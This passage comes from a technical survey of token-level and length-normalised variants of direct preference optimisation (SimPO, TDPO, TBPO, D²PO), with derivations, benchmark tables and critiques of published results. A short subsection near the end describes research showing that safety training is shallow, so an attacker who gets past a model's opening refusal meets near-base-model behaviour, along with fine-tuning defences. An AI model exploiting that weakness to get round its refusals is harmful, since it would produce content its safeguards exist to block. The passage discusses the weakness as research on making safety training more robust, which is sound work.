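| SimPO | 21.5% | 1,868 | 44.7% | 1,825 |

R-DPO shortened responses as intended and scored slightly higher than DPO. Models trained with CPO, which sums log-probabilities with no offset, produced some of the longest responses and scored poorly. SimPO scored best on both models, but on Mistral 7B its responses were 26% longer than DPO's, so averaging log-probabilities over tokens doesn't guarantee short responses. Other papers report different scores for SimPO, and the figures here are comparable only with one another.

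Part of SimPO's advantage comes from length normalisation rather than from dropping the reference model. On Mistral 7B, length-normalised DPO reached 21.0%, almost level with SimPO. On Mistral 7B Instruct, however, it scored 21.7%, below plain DPO's 26.8%. Meng and colleagues point to a difference in the data, as chosen responses were clearly longer than rejected ones in the first dataset but similar in length in the second. It is therefore worth comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses before deciding whether to normalise.

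The preference labels also affect the size of SimPO's advantage over DPO. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama 3 Instruct data with a stronger reward model, DPO's raw win rate rose to 47.5%, the same as SimPO's. SimPO still led by 5.5 points after the length adjustment because its responses were shorter.

Developers of openly documented models have mostly kept the reference model. The Allen Institute for AI adopted length-normalised DPO for Tülu 3 in late 2024 and used it again for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Liquid AI describes a custom DPO with length normalisation for LFM2 (2025). Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 (2025) with anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that separately raises the chosen response's log-ratio and lowers the rejected one's, instead of acting only on the difference between them.

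## Adding a divergence or preference term at every token

The length corrections above change how much each token's log-ratio counts, while token-level DPO (TDPO) and token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO) change the model of preference at each prefix. TDPO adds a KL divergence to the margin at every prefix, and TBPO treats every next token as a separate comparison. Both start from a narrower objective than RLHF's. The goal is one step of improvement on the reference model rather than the best policy overall.

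### One step of improvement over the reference model

Suppose the policy chooses only the next token and the reference model writes the rest of the response. Let $Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ be the expected reward when the policy adds token $a$ to prefix $s$ under this arrangement, and let $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the average of $Q^{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's own choices of $a$. The difference $A^{\text{ref}} = Q^{\text{ref}} - V^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's advantage. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, maximise this advantage at each prefix, minus a reverse KL penalty:

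$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The solution has the usual exponential form, with a normaliser $Z(s)$ for each prefix. In logarithms,

$$\beta h(s,a) = Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a) - \beta\log Z(s),$$

where $h(s,a)$ is the optimal policy's log-ratio for that token. Now average both sides over the reference model's choices. The left side becomes a forward KL with a minus sign, and the right side becomes $V^{\text{ref}}(s) - \beta\log Z(s)$, so

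$$\beta\log Z(s) = V^{\text{ref}}(s) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Substituting this back gives the advantage of a single token as $\beta h$ plus $\beta$ times the forward KL at its prefix. Over a whole response, the advantages telescope to the total reward minus $V^{\text{ref}}(s_0)$, which is the same for both responses in a pair. The forward KL terms remain. Their sum is the sequential KL divergence,

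$$D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

and the margin is $\beta\Delta + \beta D(y_w) - \beta D(y_l)$.

In the fully optimal derivation nothing is left over, because the value of the prefix that a token leads to is also the normaliser at that prefix, and the two cancel at the next step. Here the value after a token is a plain average, since the reference model takes over, while the normaliser is a soft maximum. The normaliser is larger by exactly $\beta$ times the forward KL. (f-DPO, by contrast, can put a forward KL in the objective itself.)

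The earlier two-token example, in which only the right method followed by the right answer earns a reward, shows the correction at work. At $\beta = 1$, the one-step optimal policy gives:

| Response | Sum of log-ratios | Sequential KL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right method, right answer | +0.60 | 0.15 | +0.75 |
| Right method, wrong answer | −0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Wrong method, either answer | −0.28 | 0.03 | −0.25 |

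The failed responses all earn nothing, but their log-ratios alone would rank one above the other. Adding the sequential KL makes them equal again.

The one-step policy is also slightly worse, picking the right method 62% of the time against 65% for the RLHF optimum, because it values the method as though the reference model would then guess the answer. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) derives the same identity for reinforcement learning, with the policy that generated the data replacing the reference model. It shows that the token-level solutions multiply to the whole-response optimum only if the leftover normalisers add up to the same amount for every response, and that replacing the advantages with optimal soft values restores that optimum. TDPO therefore needs its extra term because it uses a simpler objective, and DPO's derivation is not missing a KL term.

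### The two TDPO losses

The first version puts the derived margin straight into the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \beta[D(y_l) - D(y_w)]\big).$$

This loss resembles DPO with a KL penalty, except that the sign of the penalty is reversed on the chosen response. A larger $D(y_w)$ raises the margin and lowers the loss, which encourages the model to move away from the reference model on that response.

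The gradient with respect to the logits shows how strong this effect is. For a token in the chosen response, DPO raises that token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability under the policy. Adding the forward KL replaces the policy's probability with the reference model's. If the policy already gives the token 99% and the reference model gave it 20%, DPO's push has almost vanished, at 0.01, while TDPO₁'s is still 0.8. (Both figures leave out the factor that weights the whole pair.)

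The same substitution helps on the rejected response. When DPO pushes a rejected token down, it raises the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, which strengthens whatever the policy already favours. TDPO₁ instead raises them in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model.

The second version keeps the helpful half:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \alpha\beta[D(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}(D(y_w))]\big).$$

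The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats its argument as a constant during differentiation. $D(y_w)$ still affects the pair's weight, but training can no longer lower the loss by increasing $D(y_w)$. Zeng and colleagues say they did this for stability, to avoid the faster growth in KL on the chosen side. The coefficient $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5, controls the strength of the correction.

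These changes make the KL term a penalty. Suppose annotators split evenly between two responses. In TDPO₁, the KL gradients from the two labels have opposite signs and cancel. In TDPO₂, each label lowers the KL on whichever response lost, so both pull the policy back towards the reference model. This pull fades as the pair becomes well ranked, like the rest of the gradient. The derivation no longer applies to TDPO₂, because it requires $\alpha = 1$ and gradients through both KL terms.

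### Computing the loss from the logits

DPO needs one log-probability per response token from each model. TDPO needs the whole next-token distribution at every position:

1. Run the policy and the frozen reference model on the prompt and response, and apply log-softmax to both sets of logits.
2. At each position, look up the log-probability of the actual next token under both models and subtract to get $h_t$.
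3. At the same position, sum $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\log\pi_{\text{ref}} - \log\pi_\theta)$ over the vocabulary to get the forward KL.
4. Mask out the prompt and padding, then sum both quantities over the response.
5. Combine the two responses' sums, detaching the chosen response's KL for TDPO₂, and apply the log-sigmoid.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy assigns them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the response contains the first token, then $h_t = \log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336$ and the forward KL is 0.092.

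The code listing in the TDPO paper's appendix applies the log-sigmoid directly to per-position values. Anyone adapting it has to add the mask and the sum over tokens first, or the code will apply a separate logistic loss at each position.

TDPO needs no more forward passes than DPO with a live reference model, but it uses more memory. With Llama 3's vocabulary and two bytes per number, each model's logits for a pair of 500-token responses take about 250 megabytes. Storing the reference model's full distributions in advance is impractical for the same reason as with ε-DPO.

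### What TDPO gains over DPO

Zeng and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They evaluated the models every 100 steps and plotted reward against sequential KL. Both versions of TDPO earned more reward than DPO at a given KL, and TDPO₂ did better than TDPO₁. Under DPO, the KL grew much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones, and TDPO₂ kept the two KLs closer together. Zeng and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 5 and found that larger values made the reward harder to improve.

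For the second test, they trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues:

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.33% | 4.915 |

TDPO₁ recovers most of the entropy, but nearly all of the accuracy gain comes with TDPO₂, the version that departs from the derivation.

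Neither accuracy nor entropy is a good measure of response quality. Zeng and colleagues describe accuracy ambiguously, as that of the generated responses relative to the chosen ones. In DPO experiments, accuracy usually means how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, and a model that does this well can still write poor responses. Entropy, which they estimated from 25 samples per prompt, rises both when a model has several good answers and when it is less coherent. They also used GPT-4 to judge responses on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, where TDPO₂ had a higher win rate than the other methods.

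DPO's accuracy in the table also looks low. An earlier comparison of divergences, which used the same dataset and base model, reported 67.19% for ordinary DPO, level with TDPO₂ in the table. The earlier study's forward-KL result, 54.30%, was close to the table's. Differences between the studies may explain the eight-point gap between their DPO results, but that gap is as large as the improvement claimed for TDPO₂ over DPO.

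Later tests are less favourable. Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, a paper that shares an author with TDPO's, repeated the IMDb experiment with values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 20. TDPO₂ allowed slightly more KL than TDPO₁ and reached no higher reward, the opposite of the original ordering. They also trained StarCoder-1B to write Python programs that pass their tests:

| Method | HumanEval, first attempt | MBPP, first attempt |
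|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.22% | 17.83% |
| DPO | 14.61% | 21.36% |
| TDPO₁ | 14.46% | 21.58% |
| TDPO₂ | 13.30% | 19.93% |

TDPO₂ also did worse than DPO when the model had 10 or 100 attempts. Christopoulou and colleagues conclude that limiting divergence keeps a model close to its starting point but does not guarantee higher reward or better performance on other tasks. These models are all small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters in the dialogue and film-review tests, so the results below on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models deserve more weight.

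### The same term in models that read images

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, adapt TDPO₂'s token term to models that describe images, where the main problem is hallucination: mentioning objects that are not in the picture. CHiP (cross-modal hierarchical DPO) adds up four losses. One is ordinary DPO on the text, and another is DPO on a pair of images, one of them blurred with noise, with the same response. The third gives extra weight to the segments that differ between the two responses. The fourth is the token term, with a weight of 0.1:

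$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\beta D(y_w)\big) - \beta D(y_l).$$

Moving this expression outside the log-sigmoid makes the chosen response's KL a constant that has no effect on training. Because training minimises the total loss, the formula as printed also rewards a larger KL on the rejected response, whereas TDPO₂ penalises it. An implementer who wants TDPO₂'s behaviour has to reverse the sign.

Before training, 14.1% of responses from LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model, contained hallucinations on the Object HalBench benchmark. DPO reduced this to 11.0% and CHiP to 4.9%. Without its token term, CHiP reached 6.1%, so the term accounts for little of the difference, about three or four responses on 300 test items. On another benchmark, CHiP also lowered the share of real objects that the model mentioned from 61.0% to 57.8%, so part of the reduction in hallucinations may come from saying less.

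### A preference model for each next token

TDPO still assumes that annotators compare whole responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, replace this assumption with a Bradley-Terry model at each step. At step $t$, TBPO compares the chosen response's next token, given the chosen prefix, with the rejected response's next token, given the rejected prefix:

$$p(a^w_t \succ a^l_t) = \sigma\big(S(s^w_t,a^w_t) - S(s^l_t,a^l_t)\big).$$

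The score $S$ is $Q^{\text{ref}}$ in one variant, TBPO-Q, and $A^{\text{ref}}$ in the other, TBPO-A. Both come from TDPO's one-step objective, so the formulas above convert them into log-ratios. The margin at one step is

$$m_t = \beta\big[h^w_t - h^l_t + b(s^w_t) - b(s^l_t)\big],$$

where the baseline $b(s)$ is $\log Z(s)$ for TBPO-Q and the forward KL for TBPO-A. The baselines are necessary because the two responses usually have different prefixes by step $t$, so terms that depend only on the prefix do not cancel.

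If the responses are equally long, TBPO-A's step margins add up to exactly TDPO₁'s margin. TDPO₁ sums the step margins and applies one loss function to the total, while TBPO applies a loss function at every step and averages the results.

That curve comes from density-ratio matching. Let $R_t = e^{-m_t}$, the model's odds that the chosen token loses. For any strictly convex function $F$, the Bregman divergence

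$$F(R_{\text{data}}) - F(R_t) - F'(R_t)\,(R_{\text{data}} - R_t)$$

is the gap between $F$ and its tangent line, and it is zero only when the model's odds equal the true odds $R_{\text{data}}$. Nobody knows the true odds for a given pair. But they enter the part that training can change only through a product with the chance of winning, and that product is just the chance of losing. One can therefore replace the term by the same term with the two tokens swapped, which turns $R_t$ into $1/R_t$. What remains needs only labelled pairs:

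$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[F'(R_t)R_t - F(R_t) - F'(1/R_t)\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the length of the shorter response, so the loss omits the end of the longer one, including the final answer if it comes there.

Choosing $F(R) = R\log R - (1+R)\log(1+R)$ gives twice the logistic loss. Nguyen and colleagues use a different function in their experiments, and with their settings the loss at each step is $\frac14(e^{-m_t} - m_t - 1)$. This has the same slope and curvature as the logistic loss at $m_t = 0$, but the magnitude of its slope always stays above $\frac14$, so the gradient with respect to $m_t$ never vanishes, even for correctly ranked tokens.

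Splitting the margin between steps matters more than the curve. Suppose a pair has a total margin of 5 over 250 tokens. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.007, so it has little further effect on training. In TBPO, the average step margin is 0.02 and the slope is 0.495, nearly the same as at the start of training. TBPO therefore keeps training on pairs that have almost no effect in DPO, and it depends more on the learning-rate schedule to stop.

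### What optimality TBPO preserves

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises the loss is the optimal policy for the one-step objective, if the model is flexible enough and the data covers every case. This policy is TDPO₁'s target and differs from the RLHF optimum.

The theorem also assumes that token comparisons follow the token-level model, but datasets contain no such comparisons. TBPO instead applies the whole pair's label at every step, so each token in the chosen response counts as a winner. Nguyen and colleagues say that these are not simply copied labels, because each comparison depends on its prefix and the baselines correct for differences between prefixes. However, the loss still gives every step the same label.

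There is still a reasonable case for this with TBPO-Q. A label for the finished responses is a noisy measure of each prefix's quality, and averaging over many continuations would reduce the noise. In the two-token example, if the reference model writes the answers, responses with the right method beat those with the wrong one in 61.6% of labels. The difference in $Q^{\text{ref}}$ at the first token gives a prediction of 62.2%. At the second token, a fully correct response is predicted to beat a wrong-method response 73% of the time, exactly the rate in the labels.

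TBPO-A predicts only 62% for that second comparison because the label reflects the value of the prefix, which an advantage leaves out. Its preference model therefore does not fit the labels even in this small example. The averaging is also mostly hypothetical with real data, since long prefixes rarely repeat.

The two variants estimate their baselines differently. TBPO-Q trains a small network on the language model's final hidden state to predict $\log Z(s)$, without letting the gradient flow back into the language model. TBPO-A replaces the optimal policy with the current one and estimates the KL divergence from a token $a$ sampled from the reference model, as $r - 1 - \log r$ with $r = \pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$.

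### TBPO's results and the cost of each method

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback. The averages below cover six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. BPO is an earlier method that applies the same family of curves to whole responses. The last column gives training time on four H100 processors, relative to DPO's 1 hour 52 minutes:

| Method | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Time |
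|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 18.49 | 63.82 | 68.67 | – |
| DPO | 59.30 | 34.87 | 66.24 | 74.20 | 1.00 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 32.90 | 65.72 | 73.22 | Not reported |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 28.65 | 67.91 | 75.10 | 1.33 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 39.34 | 70.38 | 78.92 | 1.54 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 39.04 | 70.50 | 79.22 | 1.41 |

TDPO beat DPO on Llama 3 but scored below it on Mistral, where it lost six points on school mathematics. TBPO beat both methods on both models. BPO scored slightly below DPO, which suggests that TBPO's gain comes from working token by token rather than from the choice of curve.

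Setting the baselines to zero on Llama 3 reduced TBPO's average to 68.37, still above TDPO, so the baselines provide about half of the gain over DPO and the per-step loss provides the rest. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the near tie between the two variants to both estimating the same correction. But $\beta\log Z(s)$ exceeds $\beta$ times the forward KL by $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$, so the two quantities are different. The tie instead suggests that the exact preference model matters little in practice.

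TBPO-Q had a win rate on MT-Bench of 66–68% against TDPO and 73–77% against DPO, with two language models as judges. TBPO's answers to the Anthropic dialogues were shorter than the other methods' answers, so length does not explain its higher win rates there. Swapping the labels of 10% of the training pairs lowered the benchmark average of both TBPO variants by about three points, to slightly below that of TDPO trained on clean labels.

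The comparison has two weaknesses. DPO, TDPO and TBPO all used $\beta = 0.1$ and the same learning rate, although the same values have different effects in a loss that sums over tokens and one that averages over them. The published standard errors, which reach about 1.5 points on individual benchmarks, account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. A team with time for one experiment should tune DPO first, then test whether TBPO still improves on it.

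TBPO-A estimates the KL from one sampled token, but in these runs it was no faster than TDPO, which computes the KL exactly. TBPO-Q was slower than both, but it needs only one log-probability per response token from the reference model, which a team can compute in advance, as with DPO.

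## Discounting later tokens and later turns

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. DPO and most of its variants leave $\gamma$ at 1. Temporal-decay DPO (D²PO) discounts later tokens, and direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO) gives less weight to the later turns of an agent's task.

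### One loss with two readings

Suppose the objective discounts both the token rewards and the token KL penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

As Brown and colleagues point out, the token penalties add up to the KL over whole responses only when $\gamma = 1$, so discounting changes the penalty as well as the reward. The best policy at each prefix still has the exponential form. The identity for a single token changes in one place, where the value of the next prefix shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$:

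$$\beta h^*_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Adding these up directly no longer works, because each intermediate value appears with coefficient $\gamma$ at one token and $-1$ at the next. Multiplying the identity for token $t$ by $\gamma^t$ fixes this. Each intermediate value then appears with equal and opposite coefficients, and over a complete response only the start value remains:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\beta h^*_t = \sum_t\gamma^t r_t - V(s_0).$$

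If annotators' preferences follow the difference in discounted reward, $V(s_0)$ cancels between the two responses and the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t h^w_t - \beta\sum_t\gamma^t h^l_t\Big).$$

The same loss can be derived from an undiscounted reward with a KL penalty whose strength falls from $\beta$ at the first token to $\beta\gamma^t$ at token $t$, because the weight $\beta\gamma^t$ depends only on the position. The two objectives are algebraically identical, since $\gamma^t r_t$ can be renamed as the reward. If the reward is discounted, we assume that annotators care little about the end of a response, whereas if only the penalty fades, we assume that they care about the whole response. The fading penalty then lets the policy move further from the reference model later in the response.

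The earlier two-token example, in which only the right method followed by the right answer earns a reward of 1, shows what each reading predicts. Here $\beta = 1$, and $\gamma$ is 0.5 to make the effect visible:

| Assumption | Annotators prefer a success to a failure | Policy picks the right method | Policy then gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 73% | 65% | 73% |
| Discounted reward | 62% | 58% | 73% |
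| Undiscounted reward, fading penalty | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Changing the loss doesn't change the labels in a dataset. If annotators prefer successes 73% of the time, training to convergence with the discounted loss produces the bottom row, where the second token moves further than under DPO. So on a fixed dataset, discounting amounts to a weaker KL penalty on later tokens.

Discounting the reward itself has a different effect, which Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use to shorten reasoning. They discount a reward for correct final answers. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the discounted reward is approximately

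$$p\,\big[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability of success and $L$ is the average length of a successful response. Accuracy dominates and length breaks ties. They prove that a policy which stays optimal as $\gamma$ approaches 1 is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest successful responses. The result fails if $\gamma$ is too low. At $\gamma = 0.98$, a model that guesses correctly 10% of the time in 50 tokens earns about 16 times the discounted reward of one that is always right in 300 tokens. A preference loss creates this pressure towards short answers only if the labels already contain it.

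Discounting, like other token weights, has a different effect in a short training run than when training reaches the optimum. In a short run, the heavily weighted early tokens change most, so using discounting to concentrate learning at the start of a response depends on stopping training well before the optimum.

### Temporal-decay DPO

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced D²PO, which uses this loss with $\beta = 0.1$ and usually $\gamma = 0.98$. With that $\gamma$, the weight falls to about half by token 34 of the response, 0.13 by token 100 and 0.002 by token 300. The weights add up to at most 50 however long the response is, which also reduces length bias. In the earlier example, where training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a 200-token response's lead over a 100-token one falls from 2 to about 0.12.

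The motivation for discounting later tokens came from comparing instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo with the same models after DPO training. For all three, the KL divergence between the two versions was largest at the start of a response and shrank at later positions. The probabilities the models assigned to tokens also rose over the response, reaching about 0.9. Shao and colleagues infer that early tokens matter most for alignment and have the most room to improve.

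The inference isn't enough to decide how to weight the tokens. The models in the plot were trained with ordinary DPO, which gives early tokens no extra weight, and early tokens still changed most. Later tokens may change less because the preceding text leaves few plausible continuations. The benchmarks are needed to test whether discounting improves the responses.

The main experiments used on-policy data. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the starting model wrote five responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

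| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Response length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47.2% | 37.6% | 1,566 | 44.1% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 53.4% | 47.0% | 1,737 | 56.7% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 57.1% | 54.5% | 1,948 | 65.2% |
| SimPO | 58.4% | 54.5% | 1,871 | 65.0% |
| D²PO, γ = 0.99 | 57.4% | 54.0% | 1,843 | 63.9% |
| D²PO, γ = 0.98 | 59.7% | 57.2% | 1,950 | 66.4% |
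| D²PO, γ = 0.95 | 59.0% | 58.4% | 2,034 | 65.5% |
| D²PO, γ = 1.01 | 48.1% | 38.7% | 1,592 | 43.7% |

The paper's main comparison is with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, which D²PO beats by 6.3 points on the length-controlled win rate and 9.7 on Arena-Hard. Against DPO at $\beta = 0.01$, reported only in the appendix, the leads shrink to 2.7 and 1.2. The second comparison is fairer because it comes closest to isolating the effect of discounting. On a 500-token response, D²PO's weights add up to 50, a tenth of DPO's total at the same $\beta$. DPO at $\beta = 0.01$ therefore puts the same total weight on the response as D²PO, but spreads it evenly across the tokens.

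D²PO retains some gain over DPO at $\beta = 0.01$. Its length-controlled win rate was 3.6 points higher with Llama 3 8B and 4.8 points higher with Mistral NeMo 12B. On Arena-Hard, it was 2.1 points ahead with Llama but 1.3 points behind with Mistral. With Gemma 2 27B, it led by 1.5 points on length-controlled win rate and 1.2 points on Arena-Hard. Discounting probably helps a little on general chat, but much of the published advantage comes from a smaller effective $\beta$.

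By default, D²PO counts positions from the start of the prompt, which lowers the effective $\beta$ further. After a 100-token prompt, the first response token has a weight of 0.13, so its effective $\beta$ is 0.013. Both responses share the prompt, so the partition function still cancels, but pairs with long prompts get a much weaker penalty and a smaller gradient. Shao and colleagues also tried counting from the first response token, which also beat DPO but did clearly worse than the default. Anyone who reimplements D²PO with response-only positions should therefore retune $\beta$.

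### Choosing γ and the shape of the decay

With on-policy data, $\gamma = 0.98$ gave the best length-controlled win rate on all three main models, and $\gamma = 0.95$ gave the best raw win rate on all three. With off-policy data (the original UltraFeedback responses), lower values of $\gamma$ tended to produce longer answers. On Gemma 2 9B, the average length rose from 1,546 for DPO to 1,746 at $\gamma = 0.98$ and 1,929 at $\gamma = 0.95$. So discounting doesn't reliably shorten responses, even though it limits how much length can add to the margin.

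Shao and colleagues also tried $\gamma$ slightly above 1, which gives later tokens more weight. Performance fell back almost to the starting model's level at 1.01, and training on Gemma collapsed at 1.02. They take this as evidence that early tokens are crucial. However, at $\gamma = 1.01$ the weights over 500 tokens add up to about 29 times their total under DPO, so the KL penalty is also far stronger. An excessive penalty that held the model close to its reference would produce the same benchmark scores. A fair test would rescale the weights by a constant, so that the typical total stays the same while later tokens get a larger share.

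A similar problem affects the comparison of decay shapes on Gemma 2 9B. Here $T$ is the length of the response, and the totals assume 500 tokens, $\gamma = 0.98$ for every shape and positions counted from the start of the response:

| Decay | Weight at token $t$ | Total weight | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $\gamma^t$ | 50 | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Power law | $1/t^\gamma$ | 7 | 57.7% | 71.2% |
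| Head | 1 up to token $\gamma T$, then 0 | 490 | 54.7% | 57.4% |
| Linear | $1 - t/(\gamma T)$ up to token $\gamma T$, then 0 | 245 | 54.5% | 59.4% |

The head and linear shapes depend on the final length of the response, so they break the cancellation that the derivation needs. They also did worst, but the theory may not be the reason. Both have much larger total weights, and the head version is nearly the same as DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, with nearly the same scores. The paper states that both shapes do worse than ordinary DPO. Its tables support that only for DPO at $\beta = 0.01$, since both shapes score slightly above DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. (The printed power-law sum starts at $t = 0$, where the weight is undefined, so an implementation has to start at 1.)

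Human judges also preferred D²PO to DPO. Four evaluators each compared 50 pairs of Gemma responses from each benchmark. D²PO won 116, tied 36 and lost 48 on AlpacaEval 2, and won 107, tied 62 and lost 31 on Arena-Hard. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate was 67% on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard. The paper's text swaps these two percentages, but the ones given here follow the counts in its table.

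D²PO scored slightly higher than DPO on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, even though its discounting gives almost no weight to a final answer at token 300. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 78.5% before training, 70.5% after DPO and 72.0% after D²PO. On Gemma 2 9B, D²PO scored 88.9% and DPO 88.5%. But the training data was general chat, so the tests measured how well the models kept skills they already had. They give no evidence that a model could learn mathematics with D²PO from pairs that differ only in the final answer.

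### A bound that doesn't guarantee a best discount factor

Shao and colleagues support $\gamma < 1$ with a bound on how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimal policy when one evaluates both without discounting. Let $H$ be the maximum length, $R$ the largest possible size of a token's reward, and $\delta$ the average total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. With $G = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}$, the bound is

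$$\text{shortfall} \le 2R\,\big[(H - G) + G^2\delta\big].$$

As $\gamma$ rises, $G$ rises too, so the term $H - G$ falls and $G^2\delta$ grows. The bound can still be smallest at $\gamma = 0$ or $\gamma = 1$, because one term can change faster than the other over the whole range. Shao and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that the minimum must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The derivative with respect to $G$ is proportional to $2\delta G - 1$, which is zero at $G = 1/(2\delta)$, but $G$ can only lie between 1 and $H$. The bound is smallest at $\gamma = 0$ if $\delta$ is at least one half, and at $\gamma = 1$, which is ordinary DPO, if $\delta$ is at most $1/(2H)$.

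For $H = 500$, the bound favours $\gamma = 0.98$ only if $\delta$ is about 0.01. Even then, it allows a shortfall of 950$R$, close to the maximum possible shortfall of 1,000$R$. The argument also assumes that $\delta$ stays fixed as $\gamma$ varies, although changing $\gamma$ changes the trained policy. In practice, $\gamma$ has to be chosen by experiment.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

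Research on refusals found the same pattern but drew the opposite lesson. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that the differences between safety-trained models and their base models shrink as the response goes on, and links this to several attacks. If training has mainly taught a model to open with a refusal, an attacker who gets past the opening faces something close to the base model. This is a reason to train later tokens more, but discounting with $\gamma = 0.98$ gives harmful content that starts at token 100 at most 13% of the weight of the opening words.

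The paper also proposes a defence for when someone fine-tunes a model that already has safety training. Its fine-tuning loss constrains the model's next-token distribution most tightly at the early positions, so that further training cannot easily erase the refusal. In the fading-penalty reading, D²PO has a similar schedule, with a penalty that starts strong and weakens at later tokens. But the safety constraint is meant to preserve the first tokens, whereas D²PO is meant to change them and relies on a short training run to do so. The right schedule also depends on the reference model, because a strong early penalty is useful only if that model already opens its responses well.

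A token's position is only a rough guide to whether it matters for safety behaviour. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead compares the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base model assign to each token on harmful questions. It selects the 50 vocabulary items with the largest differences and constrains them during fine-tuning.

### Regret and unfinished segments

So far, each pair has contained two complete responses to the same prompt. In multi-turn tasks, annotators may compare segments that start in different situations or stop before the task is finished. The values at the ends of the segments then don't cancel.

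The usual preference model scores a segment by its partial return, the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed scoring it by regret, which measures how far the choices in the segment fell short of the best available ones. Suppose annotators see only the first token in the two-token example. The reward so far is zero for both methods, so partial return predicts a 50–50 split. The right method has an advantage of 0.26 and the wrong one −0.36, so regret predicts that 65% of annotators will prefer the right method.

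The two models coincide if transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Single-turn DPO meets all three conditions, so one can derive the standard method of fine-tuning language models from either model, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes. For unfinished segments, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reports that a set of human preferences was more likely under the regret model, which also needed fewer labels.

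*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) turns the regret model into a supervised loss. Its negated regret is the sum of optimal advantages, and under an entropy bonus the optimal policy's log-probability is proportional to the advantage. With a KL penalty, the version that *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) restates, the advantage of one action is simply $\beta h^*_t$. Substituting discounted advantages into the logistic model gives

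$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t h^w_t - \beta\sum_t\gamma^t h^l_t\Big),$$

where the sums run over the segments that the annotator saw. This is the D²PO loss again, but the derivation no longer relies on cancellation. Each term is already an advantage, with the value of its own starting point subtracted. The segments can therefore stop early, start in different places or have different lengths. The price is a stronger assumption about annotators, who must judge each choice against the best one available.

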